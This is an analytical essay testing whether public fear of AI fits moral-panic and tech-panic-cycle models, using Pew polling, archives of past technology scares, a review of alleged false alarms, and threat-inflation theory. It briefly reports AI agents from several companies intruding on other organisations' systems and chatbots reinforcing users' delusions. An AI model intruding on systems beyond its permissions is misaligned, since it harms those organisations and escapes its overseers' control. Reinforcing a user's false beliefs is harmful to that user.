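Attention to ChatGPT rose suddenly. More than half of the Dutch respondents had heard of it within about three months of its release, and news coverage peaked and then declined within the year. In the spring of 2023, the average Dutch view of ChatGPT's effect on society worsened by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, then recovered by the autumn. This was something like a small panic, but the shift was too slight to be much of an outcry.

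Over a longer period, concern about AI looks less volatile. Anthis and colleagues cite an analysis by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz of 30 years of coverage in *The New York Times*, which found growing concern about losing control of AI and growing hope for its use in health care. Fast and Horvitz published it in 2017, so neither ChatGPT nor the campaigns of 2023 can have caused that rise. Opposition to data centres also built up over time. Semafor reports that a few years ago their effects on energy and the environment were discussed mostly in Facebook groups and community newsletters. By October 2026, the Milan demonstration could draw on around 40 local committees.

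If panics are temporary, as Cohen insisted, a fear that has grown for decades and led to the creation of committees looks more like an ordinary political conflict, even if single episodes within it flare up and die down. The fear could still collapse, which would give sceptics a better case on this criterion than they have now.

### Disproportion

The evidence so far can't show whether the reaction is excessive. In the last round, the Dutch respondents rated ChatGPT's effect on society at an average of 3.59 out of 7, but judging whether that is too gloomy or too cheerful requires a separate estimate of the effect. Judging whether the protests are excessive requires one too.

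Meter readings and bills can provide that estimate for data centres. The estimate for an AI catastrophe has to come from tests, incidents and arguments, which are unrelated to how newspapers or protesters behave.

Even where research on actual users exists, its findings can be mixed. Luccioni and LaCroix cite findings that early fears about AI companions, such as social isolation and the replacement of human relationships, are often exaggerated. Anthis and colleagues list studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness and suicidal thoughts, but also work on dependency and on "delusional spirals", in which a companion reinforces a user's false beliefs. A fear of chatbots could be excessive for most users but well founded for a vulnerable minority, and an average across the public would hide that difference.

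## What does the tech panic cycle predict, and has it happened?

The criteria for a moral panic describe an existing alarm, while the tech panic cycle also predicts that people will worry less about AI the more they use it. ChatGPT has been public for almost four years, long enough for a first check, and worry in the United States has not gone down.

### Four stages and three turning points

Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn published the first version of the model in *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). They built on the research firm Gartner's "hype cycle", in which expectations of a new product overshoot, collapse and then settle. ITIF calls the panic cycle a corollary of the hype cycle but "far more pernicious", because it can slow the spread of useful products and lead to bad policy.

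The original model covered only privacy. As ITIF's president, Atkinson extended it to AI in *Economic and Labor Force Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), his testimony to a California state commission. Grady and Castro later applied it to generative AI, which produces text, images and music.

| Stage | What happens | What ends it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusting Beginnings | Few people outside the field know the technology, and fear is low | The Point of Panic: campaigners raise the alarm and the public believes them |
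| Rising Panic | News media, politicians and threatened industries repeat and enlarge the claims | The Height of Hysteria: fear peaks |
| Deflating Fears | People use the technology and see its benefits and limits | The Point of Practicality: most people stop believing the warnings |
| Moving On | The technology becomes ordinary | Campaigners turn to a newer technology, and the cycle restarts |

In Atkinson's model, critics can claim almost anything at the peak of a panic without losing credibility, because people who have never used the technology cannot tell a sound warning from an absurd one. Then people try it, learn what it can and cannot do, and begin to dismiss the wilder claims. New events may still cause "micro-panics", but these pass quickly once people see that the harm is small compared with the benefits.

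Grady and Castro blame tech panics on elites, who resent cheap access to something they used to control, as well as on threatened industries, professional critics and news outlets. The 2015 report also accused privacy professionals of inflating risks because companies pay them to manage those risks. Adam Thierer of the Mercatus Center rejects that charge in a mostly admiring review, *New ITIF Study on "Privacy Panics"* (Technology Liberation Front, 2015). He had worked with many of these professionals and found that most were trying to calm such panics.

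In March 2023 Vice Media ran a headline claiming that GPT, OpenAI's language model, would affect the jobs of 80 per cent of US workers. According to Grady and Castro, the researchers it was based on had said only that about 80 per cent of workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected. The headline was misleading, but exaggeration like this may not explain the public's fears. The Dutch study of ChatGPT found no significant link between exposure to negative coverage and pessimism.

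### The evidence offered, and the rule drawn from it

Most of the evidence for the model is historical, from the portable camera to the cinema. *The Sky is Not Falling* (Castro, 2015) gives a more recent example, with a chart of the number of articles on RFID privacy from 2000 to 2015. RFID tags are small radio labels that a scanner can read from a distance. The number of articles measures how interested journalists are. It would fall if the fear had been groundless, but also if companies had fixed the problem or editors had grown bored with RFID. The share of all RFID articles that raised privacy, and data on what happened to people's information over the same period, would be more informative.

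ITIF also cited a January 2016 survey in which the Pew Research Center asked Americans about six situations where they would give up personal information in return for a benefit. ITIF's *Pew Survey Offers Further Evidence of the Privacy Panic Cycle* noted that people were most accepting of older technologies, such as workplace cameras, and least accepting of newer ones, such as smart thermostats. Respondents approved of cameras to catch workplace theft by 54 per cent to 24. In a 2005 survey, 15 per cent had agreed with such cameras and 43 per cent had disagreed, though ITIF admits the surveys used different methods.

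Comparing old technologies with new ones is also difficult because the old ones are those that survived. ITIF itself mentions Google Glass, a head-mounted computer. Seven in ten consumers said they would not use it because of privacy concerns, and Google had discontinued it by 2015. A later survey of familiar technologies would leave out failed products like this, making it look as though people come to accept every new technology.

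The model's supporters use this evidence to advise legislators. According to ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015), Castro said that policymakers should not react to worried polls and should step in only when there is clear harm. Grady and Castro go further and recommend a halt to new laws aimed directly at generative AI until the cycle reaches its final stage. The two recommendations conflict if a clear harm appears while fear is still rising, because legislators should act under the first but wait under the second. However, Grady and Castro add that any rules that prove necessary should target actual harms.

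In Technology Liberation Front, Thierer mainly criticizes the 2015 report for not specifying which harm would be serious enough to justify alarm. He says he has made the same omission. Without such a threshold, legislators cannot tell when to stop waiting and act.

Tim Henwood (2015) makes a different objection in *Panic in Privacy City*, a post on the blog of New Zealand's privacy regulator. He argues that warnings can prevent the harm they describe because companies and legislators respond to them. One of his examples is a demonstration in which security researchers hacked a Jeep after years of unheeded warnings. A graph of public concern looks the same whether the fear faded because somebody fixed the problem or because it was a false alarm, so the graph by itself can't show that the warnings were wrong.

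### Orben's cycle

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes a similar pattern in four stages but assigns the blame differently. First, the public becomes worried about a new technology, usually because of its effect on children. Politicians gain from taking up the worry but leave scientists to find the answer. The scientists have no theory that carries over from earlier technologies, so they begin with the same crude questions as their predecessors. Before they have produced useful evidence, a newer technology arrives and the cycle starts again.

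Orben complains that nobody finds out in time whether the fears are false. She does not assume that they are, but ITIF treated her as an ally anyway. The introduction to her work in ITIF's podcast *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020) includes the phrase "generations of fear mongers".

The two models also differ on why fear ends. Castro and his colleagues think people learn from experience that the technology is safe. In the cases Orben reviews, research never settled the public's concerns, and people moved on to worrying about something newer. If she is right, fear of AI could stay high until people find something newer to worry about, however many of them use AI.

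Orben also argues against waiting for the last stage. She cites David Collingridge, who wrote in 1980 that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are plain, society has adapted to it and control has become slow and expensive. Her example is Britain's attempt to impose age checks on online pornography long after adults and children had got used to open access. The checks would have required databases of very sensitive personal information. She has doubts about the precautionary principle too, since it can block useful technology. She thinks policy on new technology may always be something of a gamble because the evidence comes too late.

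### Has concern fallen as use has risen?

At least three predictions follow from the ITIF model. Concern about AI should fall as use rises, users should worry less than non-users, and coverage of the dangers should dwindle.

The Pew Research Center has the longest series of survey data on the first prediction. Since 2021, it has asked Americans how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. The table shows the percentage who are more concerned than excited, from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

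| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the overall rise came in the eight months after ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that the 2021 question was worded slightly differently, but this does not explain the jump, because the surveys on either side of it used the same question. A sharp rise followed by a plateau fits the model up to its peak, but the decline it predicts next has not happened.

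AI use kept growing during the plateau. About a third of US adults used chatbots in 2024 and 49 per cent did in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, which reports on a separate Pew survey. Between August 2024 and June 2026 the share who were more concerned than excited went from 51 to 52 per cent. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years rose from 64 to 71 per cent.

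A flat line is weaker evidence against the model than it looks. Suppose starting to use a chatbot makes a person 20 percentage points less likely to be mainly concerned, which would be a large effect. If an extra 16 per cent of adults became users, the national figure would fall by only about 3 points (0.16 × 20). The 2026 survey's margin of error is 1.8 points, so a fall of that size would be hard to detect, and bad news about jobs could easily cancel it.

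But the model's supporters predicted a much larger fall than 3 points. They expect most people to have stopped fearing the technology by the end of the cycle, and when ITIF (2015) announced the original report, it said that privacy concerns "rapidly dissipate" as people come to understand a product. The figure has stayed at about 50 per cent for three years, so the fall has not been rapid.

Concern among adults under 30 rose from 39 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in 2026, although most of them say they use chatbots. Pew carried out the 2026 survey in June, so the attack on Hugging Face in July cannot explain the rise. Worry about jobs is a more likely explanation, since the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent in two years. A student who finds that a chatbot writes a decent report may well become more worried about her first job.

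Americans aged 50 to 64 have behaved much more as the model predicts. Their concern peaked at 59 per cent in 2023 and has dropped at every survey since, to 47 per cent. The fall is probably too large to be sampling error. It is the best evidence for the model in the series, though the model's supporters would have to explain why familiarity calmed this group and not the young.

### Do users worry less?

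Some evidence supports the idea that familiarity reduces fear. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, a psychological study, found that personal experience with a new technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. In a 2024 Pew survey cited by The Next Web, 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next two decades, compared with 17 per cent of the public.

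Neither finding shows that using AI will calm the public. The study concerns one belief, and someone can stop thinking that chatbots corrupt children but still expect chatbots to take jobs. The experts chose to work on AI, many presumably because they already thought well of it. Simply comparing users with non-users has the same problem, since people who like a technology take it up sooner. A better test would follow the same people before and after they started using a chatbot.

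Whether people chose to use AI may matter too. In *Чому всі ненавидять штучний інтелект?* (a Ukrainian translation of his essay on why everyone hates AI), the economist Paul Krugman writes that many people dislike AI partly because they feel that others are forcing it on them. He points out that employers, including Meta and Google, now count AI use when they assess their staff. Someone who has to use a tool to keep her job will become familiar with it but may not come to like it.

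Krugman also doubts that Americans usually start out afraid of new technology. A Pew survey in 1999 found very positive attitudes to computers and technology, especially among internet users. In 2015, when social media was still fairly new, 71 per cent of Americans said technology companies had a positive effect on the country and 17 per cent disagreed. These questions were broader than Pew's question about AI, so the comparison is loose. Still, if people welcomed the internet and are wary of AI, novelty alone can't explain the difference.

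Fear also does not seem to have kept many people from using chatbots. Chatbot use grew by about half while concern stayed at its peak, even though damage to adoption is one of ITIF's main reasons for opposing technology panics. The Next Web reports that 60 per cent of adults who do not use chatbots cite lack of interest as the reason.

### Other countries, and the news

As awareness of ChatGPT spread through the Dutch panel in 2023, people ended up neither more hopeful nor more fearful, though having heard of a chatbot is only slight familiarity with it. More recent figures from outside the United States show more pessimism. In September 2026 the pollster Public First surveyed adults in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany for Politico. Support for a pause in AI development ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain, according to the Romanian outlet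 Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. More than half in every country saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity. A single poll can't show a trend, and "moderate" is a vague word, but these answers would be surprising if the public had begun to dismiss the warnings.

The decline in Dutch articles about ChatGPT during 2023 partly supports the model's prediction about coverage. But interest in one product can fade while interest in AI as a whole keeps growing, so a proper test would need a count of articles on AI risks up to 2026. It would also have to account for events that newspapers would report even without a panic. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems in 2026. It also compares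 five national polls, in which between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

### A peak that keeps moving

Sceptics were saying there was an AI panic long before ChatGPT. In January 2016, ITIF gave its annual Luddite Award to a group of scientists and public figures, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, saying they had "stirred fear and hysteria in 2015" about AI (ITIF, 2016).

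On 17 April 2017, Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, another think tank, wrote in *The Creeping Hysteria Over Artificial Intelligence* (Hagemann, 2017) that AI was at the "rising panic" stage of the curve, a placement he credited to Thierer. His evidence was a poll in which 73 per cent of Democrats and 74 per cent of Republicans wanted national regulation of AI, but people can want a technology regulated without panicking about it. Hagemann expected the panic to peak "sooner than a lot of people expect".

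Three months later, after Musk had asked a meeting of state governors for early regulation, Hagemann (2017) described a "full blown AI techno-panic" in *Have We Reached Peak AI Hysteria?* and concluded that the country was "probably on the cusp of a period of deflating dread". But in January 2018 Atkinson told the California commission that the United States was in the Rising Panic phase. In May 2023 Grady and Castro put generative AI in the same phase, "not yet at the height of hysteria".

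Pew's series began only in 2021, so dread may have deflated after July 2017, as Hagemann predicted, but if it did, it came back. Atkinson allows for micro-panics after the peak but says they quickly disappear. A 14-point jump that has lasted three years does not fit that description.

Grady and Castro say that fears of generative AI "generally remained low" until about 2020, and they date the early panic to 2022, when an AI-generated picture won a prize at a state fair. But Atkinson had already declared a panic in 2018. Both accounts can be right only if generative AI counts as a separate technology with its own cycle. That's a reasonable view, but it means that any new kind of AI can restart the cycle.

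The model is very hard to refute because almost any run of poll results fits it. None of its stages has a stated length, so if fear stays high, that can mean the peak has not arrived yet. If fear falls and then returns, the return can count as a micro-panic or as the start of a new cycle.

Because the model is vague, it is unclear how long lawmakers should wait. A legislature that had applied Grady and Castro's rule to AI in January 2018 would still be waiting. If each new kind of AI restarts the cycle, the final stage may never arrive, and the pause on AI-specific law could become permanent.

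The cycle also assumes that what people learn from using a technology will reassure them, but AI users have kept finding that it can do more than it could the year before. In 2018 Atkinson expected fear to subside as people saw that AI could do some things and not others. He told the commission that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities equal to a human's, was about as likely in the next century as an asteroid destroying the earth. He also said that nobody would ask Siri, Apple's voice assistant, whether they had cancer and then order chemotherapy drugs online. People presumably still don't order the drugs that way, but by February 2026 a fifth of chatbot users were turning to chatbots for medical advice, according to The Next Web.

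### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the model can answer that the peak is late. Atkinson gave three reasons why AI is unusually easy to fear: it could affect almost every occupation, few people understand how it works, and its name suggests a humanlike mind. Any of these might make a panic last longer than the one over RFID tags. Half of American adults still don't use chatbots, so the stage in which people grow calmer by using the technology may hardly have begun.

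*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, a philosophical paper that cites the privacy panic cycle, suggests a more modest version of the claim, that at least some moral concerns about AI may subside as people come to understand it. That is very likely true, but legislators can't use it to predict which concerns will subside.

ITIF still uses the model but has not said where AI now stands on it. Early in 2026, Atkinson wrote in *Are We in the Middle of an AI Boom or Bubble?* (2026) that inflated expectations of technology are now mostly about how bad things will get, and he called this the tech panic cycle. He listed more than a dozen complaints about AI that he considers incorrect, from job losses to higher electricity rates, but did not say which stage AI had reached or when the panic would peak or had peaked.

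Castro's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (Center for Data Innovation, September 2026) responds to new warnings from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science and put the danger at more than 10 per cent. Both men are familiar with AI, whether or not that estimate is right.

### What would count against the model?

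ITIF came closest to setting a deadline in January 2016, when it said that if Pew repeated its privacy survey "in a few years", concern about the newer technologies would have declined. If we generously read "a few" as five and count from Grady and Castro's May 2023 report, concern about AI should decline by the summer of 2028. Pew will presumably have asked its question about AI twice more by then.

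If more than 60 per cent of American adults use chatbots by then and half or more are still mainly concerned about AI, the forecast will have failed for AI in the United States. The evidence against it would be stronger if concern among under-30s also remained above its 2023 level of 42 per cent. A national figure below 40 per cent, close to its level just after ChatGPT's release, would be a success for the model. Any result in between would be open to dispute.

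The cause of even a large fall would need checking. If it followed new safety laws or a fix for a well-known danger, Henwood's explanation would fit as well as ITIF's. If it came only after the public had started worrying about a newer technology, it would support Orben's explanation. These thresholds are a matter of judgement, and defenders of the model may prefer others, but they would need to name them before the 2028 figures come out.

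## What does the record of past technology fears show?

Nobody can yet check the forecast that fear of AI will fade, so sceptics rely mostly on the alarms over earlier inventions. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People raised alarms about novels, recorded sound, the cinema and many other inventions, and those alarms were wrong.
2. The alarm about AI resembles them.
3. The alarm about AI is therefore probably wrong too.

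Judging AI fears by the record of past technology fears is an argument from a sample, like predicting an election from a poll. It works only if the cases are a fair sample of past alarms and if AI resembles the earlier technologies in ways that affect how dangerous it is.

Many of the cases are absurd. Grady and Castro cite an 1884 *Boston Globe* story about two 14-year-old boys who had left home after reading dime novels, and a report of an 11-year-old who ended up in an asylum for repeating lines from a novel. By the early 20th century, critics had turned to the dangers of reading in bed. In 1952 the *Vancouver Sun* complained that a third of British children could not read, and blamed films, television and radio.

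Grady and Castro support the second premise by quoting Tristan Harris, a social media critic who said that nobody got upset when bicycles appeared, although newspapers had accused bicycles of driving people insane. His mistake doesn't show that AI is as harmless as bicycles.

### The Pessimists Archive

Louis Anslow, a writer and technologist according to The Daily Beast, runs the Pessimists Archive, a website and newsletter that collects old newspaper clippings about the dangers of new things. In an interview for Bored Panda's *Fear Of Old Things When They Were New*, he said he started it out of frustration with cynicism about technology. He finds the clippings by searching scanned newspapers, work that once took a team of researchers. He thinks the clippings show how people can fall prey to irrational fears and how the powerful use those fears to keep their position.

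Anslow's subjects include the Walkman, radio programmes that gave legal advice, and artificial ice, which established producers attacked as unnatural. Several prominent people have applied his collection to AI. In an endorsement on the Pessimists Archive site, the AI researcher Andrew Ng wonders whether warnings of human extinction will be featured there one day.

The site's supporters fund it to defend technological progress. That doesn't make the clippings less genuine, and it matters less than how Anslow finds them. Someone who searches old newspapers for attacks on the bicycle will find them, but won't learn how many articles praised or ignored it. A clipping can also be less alarming than its headline. Axios' *We've always been afraid of technology* (2017) includes a sample from the archive with a 1999 article about the Furby, a talking toy, as an "electro-menace", but the quoted passage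 describes the toy as a threat only to parents' wallets and nerves.

Some of the predictions in collections of past technology fears came true. *Fears of Generative AI Reminiscent of Past Moral Panics* (Magid, 2024) includes the worry that sewing machines would change family life by making women economically independent. Women did become more independent and families changed, though the sewing machine was not the main cause. The fear looks foolish now mainly because few people still consider women's independence harmful.

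### The alarms that are missing

Jason Feifer, who made a history podcast with Anslow, accepted that today's fears might prove justified, but wrote that the track record of technological fear-mongering "is not strong" (Feifer, 2018). Judging that record requires counting the fears that proved right as well as those that proved wrong.

Suppose people raised 100 alarms over a century, and an archivist kept clippings of only the mistaken ones. The archive would hold 80 clippings if 20 of the alarms were right, and 20 clippings if 80 were right. The failure rate in the archive would be 100 per cent in both cases, so the archive can't be used to estimate how often alarms are right.

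Some alarms proved right, including those about asbestos, lead in petrol, and the CFC gases that damaged the ozone layer. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) has a chapter on leaded petrol, and most of its other cases are also ignored warnings. This selection makes alarms look nearly always right, whereas Anslow's clippings have the opposite bias and make them look always wrong.

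The second premise has the same problem. Suppose that 60 of the 80 mistaken alarms came with lurid headlines, and so did 15 of the 20 correct ones. That is 75 per cent of each group, so a lurid headline about AI would not help a reader judge whether the alarm is mistaken. A list of failed alarms can show that AI fears resemble them, but not that AI fears resemble failed alarms more than correct ones.

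The record of past technology fears is still useful because it shows that newspapers, doctors and at least one former president, Thomas Jefferson, were confidently wrong about new things. A confident warning is therefore weak evidence unless something else supports it.

James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes a bolder version of the argument in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He calls AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". His examples include a 1964 announcement in the *New Republic* that the world had entered an age of famine, and warnings in the early 1970s that the planet, which now has eight billion people, could not support four billion.

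But Lewis also counts a pundit's 2019 forecast that a pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. Covid-19, which he says killed 7 million over three years, began within a year. The forecast death toll was too high, but a government that had prepared for a pandemic would have done better than one that had dismissed the warning as a panic.

Lewis makes one exception, nuclear weapons, which he considers the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. No nuclear war of the kind he describes has happened, so by the standard he applies to famine, this fear also counts as failed. He still considers it justified because of what the weapons can do, and says that dismantling warheads has reduced the risk. He therefore accepts that a danger can be real even if the disaster never happens, and that people can reduce it by acting on their fear.

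### Four false alarms out of 88

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 European report, Hansen and Tickner checked supposed false alarms one by one to see how often governments regulate dangers that turn out not to exist. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged cases, most of them from a few works by critics of such scares.

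Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk was absent. They looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at national reviews, and last at individual studies.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
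| Real risk | 28 | Asbestos in schools |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The list contained seven times as many real risks as false alarms, which is awkward for sceptics because it was compiled largely by people who wanted to expose false alarms. The cases these critics listed included the destruction of the ozone layer, which was a real risk.

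But the low count of false alarms also depends on the definition. The MMR vaccine scare was a clear case of mistaken public alarm, since large studies found no link between the vaccine and autism. It isn't counted as a false alarm because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. If all eleven unregulated alarms were mistaken, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 15, still well below the 28 real risks.

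The standard of proof also makes it harder to judge an alarm false than to judge it justified. Hansen and Tickner note that the international agency that classifies carcinogens had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. If evidence of safety is that hard to obtain, many harmless things will stay "uncertain" indefinitely. When an earlier version of the review appeared in 2007, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected that its criteria could label a risk "real" even where nobody had demonstrated harm. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but stand by their main finding.

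They go too far when they conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. They examined only alleged false alarms, and the editors of the European reports were looking for missed warnings. A fair comparison would follow every warning in, say, one year's newspapers to its outcome. Their sample is also mostly chemicals, medicines and food, with none of the fears about novels or jazz that fill Anslow's archive.

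One of their four false alarms shows that a mistaken warning can still be reasonable. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new flu strain similar to the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. One soldier died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the entire US population, and about 40 million people received the vaccine before the programme stopped. The epidemic never came, but the vaccine caused some deaths, and more than 4,100 lawsuits followed.

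Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was an overreaction given what scientists knew, since every earlier new strain had led to a major epidemic. Still, officials could have taken the threat seriously without vaccinating everyone at once. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but his committee never properly discussed the idea.

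If experts correctly give each of many possible disasters a one-in-ten chance, about nine in ten of them will not happen. A long list of disasters that did not happen is therefore poor evidence against such warnings, though it is good evidence against anyone who said disaster was certain.

### Harms that people prevented

Magid also lists the "millennium bug" among past fears. Many older computer systems stored years as two digits, and people worried that the systems would fail when 1999 became 2000. He spent New Year's morning at HP's headquarters, where the chief executive told reporters that nothing horrible had happened at midnight. But companies and governments had spent years correcting their software, so the quiet New Year is consistent with either an imaginary danger or successful repairs.

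Sceptics reply that countries that prepared less also had little trouble. This comparison is the right kind of test, but it is imperfect because some of the less prepared countries had fewer old computers, and many could use software that others had already corrected.

The evidence is clearer for nitrites, which meat producers add to bacon to prevent botulism. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can form cancer-causing compounds called nitrosamines. Two critics later called the resulting alarm one of the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times". But Hansen and Tickner recount that in 1978 US regulators had ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add a substance that blocks nitrosamines from forming. Within a year of monitoring starting, nearly all bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines. Bacon stayed on sale, and anyone looking back could easily conclude that there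 had been nothing to fear.

Grady and Castro concede that society and markets often adapted to reduce risks. This weakens their first premise, since an alarm may have been right and useful if the harm failed to appear because people adapted. The concession also counts against their advice to wait before passing laws, unless people would have adapted without them.

Their account of the cinema has this problem. As home secretary in 1916, Herbert Samuel blamed films for much of the recent rise in juvenile delinquency. In 1932, back in the same office, he told Parliament that the cinema prevented more crime than it caused. Grady and Castro treat this as a sign that the panic had passed. But Britain's film censors had gone from two rules to seven by 1926, and they had approved the films that Samuel praised in 1932. The censorship may have made no difference to crime, but Samuel's change of mind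 doesn't show whether it did.

### Which past cases suit which AI fear?

A reference class is the set of past cases used to judge a new one. A sceptic who compares AI with novels and jazz will expect little harm, and a worrier who compares it with pathogens will expect a great deal, so the choice of reference class can determine the conclusion before anyone examines AI itself. A better reference class would consist of cases in which harm comes about in a similar way to the harm feared from AI.

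Grady and Castro picked books, records and films because they share three traits with generative AI: they have many uses, offer new kinds of content and make content much cheaper. These traits make older media a reasonable comparison for fears about cheating, AI art and perhaps misinformation. The record of fears about these media gives some reason for calm, although it is weaker evidence than it looks because nobody has counted the alarms that were right. But all three traits concern making content, so the comparison doesn't cover fears about actions AI agents could take, such as breaking into computer systems.

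Industrial chemicals are a useful comparison for AI harms that build up slowly and affect some people much more than others. Pollution from gas turbines at data centres is a literal example, and the dependency that some users develop on AI companions may be a similar harm. Producers often know more about such harms than the public does, and Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited scientists to cast doubt on hazards, whether or not the hazards were real. The history of industrial chemicals gives much less reason for calm than the history of media does.

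Lewis argues in the CSIS essay that fears of automation causing mass unemployment have been wrong every time, because automation created more jobs than it destroyed. That record concerns the total number of jobs, and a weaver who lost his trade was right to fear that. The record also comes from machines that could do only some kinds of work, so it would be a poor guide to AI that could do nearly all of them.

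Weapons and pathogens are a suitable comparison for the fear that someone will use AI to cause mass death. There are few cases, and a single failure could outweigh a long run of false alarms, so we can learn little from a failure rate. The risk depends on what the weapon can do and who can get it, as in Lewis's own reasoning about nuclear arms.

Anslow himself found a closer precedent for fears of cyberattacks. In April 1995, two security experts released SATAN, a program that automatically searched networks for weaknesses. An industry newspaper likened its release to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes", according to The Independent. *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (Anslow, 2026) compares the panic over SATAN with the alarm about Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that finds security flaws.

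This comparison is much better than one with the Walkman, because the feared harm is the same. But The Independent also reported that all the flaws SATAN identified were already public, so the program only made existing knowledge easier to use. A model that finds unpublished flaws would give an attacker more. The worry about weak security also had some basis in the 1990s. In late 1996, *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack* (Garfinkel, 1996) reported that the program people had feared had also shown nearly a third of the most commonly used internet sites to be highly vulnerable.

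No past technology fear is a good comparison for the fear of losing control of AI. Even nuclear weapons and pathogens differ from it, because they don't make plans or choose their targets. Anslow told Bored Panda that in the 1950s Norbert Wiener, an early AI pioneer, had raised the possibility of machines wiping out humanity. That fear hasn't been proven wrong in the way the fear of novels was, because nobody in Wiener's time could build the machines he had in mind.

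## What is threat inflation, and how is it recognised?

Scholars of threat inflation judge whether leaders exaggerated a danger by comparing what the leaders said with what the evidence supported at the time. A list of past false alarms cannot show whether people are exaggerating a new danger. Most of the cases these scholars study concern wars and weapons, where governments hold secret information and later searches or opened archives can show who was right.

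### Two definitions

Thrall and Cramer define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to raise concern beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify. An attempt counts even if it persuades nobody. Someone can describe the size of a danger correctly and still inflate it by saying that it is months away when it is decades away. Thrall and Cramer admit that many scholars, including several contributors to their own book, find the definition imperfect. One difficulty is that there may be no disinterested analysis to compare a claim with.

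Kaufmann gives a definition that is easier to apply, because it describes the claims themselves. He distinguishes inflation from "ordinary conservatism", the normal habit of erring on the side of caution, by four markers:

- Implausible claims. They go beyond "the range of ambiguity that disinterested experts would credit as plausible".
- A worst-case pattern. Leaders consistently assert the worst on factual questions that have little or no logical connection.
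- Double standards. Leaders judge intelligence in a way that favours the worst case.
- Circular logic. Each of two claims serves as the evidence for the other.

Kaufmann joins the four markers with "or", so one is enough to call something threat inflation. That makes the label easy to apply, since most politicians use a double standard now and then. A case with all four markers is much more convincing.

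### The aluminium tubes

Kaufmann argues that the US government's case for invading Iraq had all four. In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, and other officials said that Iraq was trying to import aluminium tubes "only really suited" to a nuclear weapons programme. They meant tubes for centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the form a bomb needs. According to Kaufmann, this was the only significant claim the administration could make to show that Iraq was rebuilding its own nuclear programme.

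Experts outside the government found it implausible that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges. Iraq had ordered 120,000 tubes, although the production plant it had planned before 1991 would have used only 1,000 centrifuges. Its engineers had abandoned the tubes' alloy as a centrifuge material before 1991. The tubes' coating suited rockets, and the tubes matched parts of munitions Iraq had used for fifteen years. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) examined the tubes and thought it "highly unlikely" that they could be used in centrifuges.

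Experts inside the government were more divided than Kaufmann suggests. He writes that analysts at the CIA, the Energy Department and the State Department had already rejected the claim about the tubes, but his own footnote lists the CIA director's October 2002 estimate among the documents that made it. In July 2004 the Senate intelligence committee found that the CIA had misjudged the tubes, and found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their conclusions. Kaufmann, whose article came out that summer, blames political selection and coercion rather than mistakes by the agencies. The claim was still a bad one, but some of the exaggeration probably began inside the CIA.

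The claim about the tubes was also part of a pattern of asserting the worst. Officials did so on all four questions about Saddam Hussein: whether he could be deterred, his ties to al-Qaeda, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons. These questions are mostly separate. For example, a dictator can have nerve gas without trusting terrorists who despise him. If an honest analyst had a one-in-four chance (an invented figure) of reaching the worst answer on each question, and the questions were independent, the chance of reaching it on all four would be 1 in 256.

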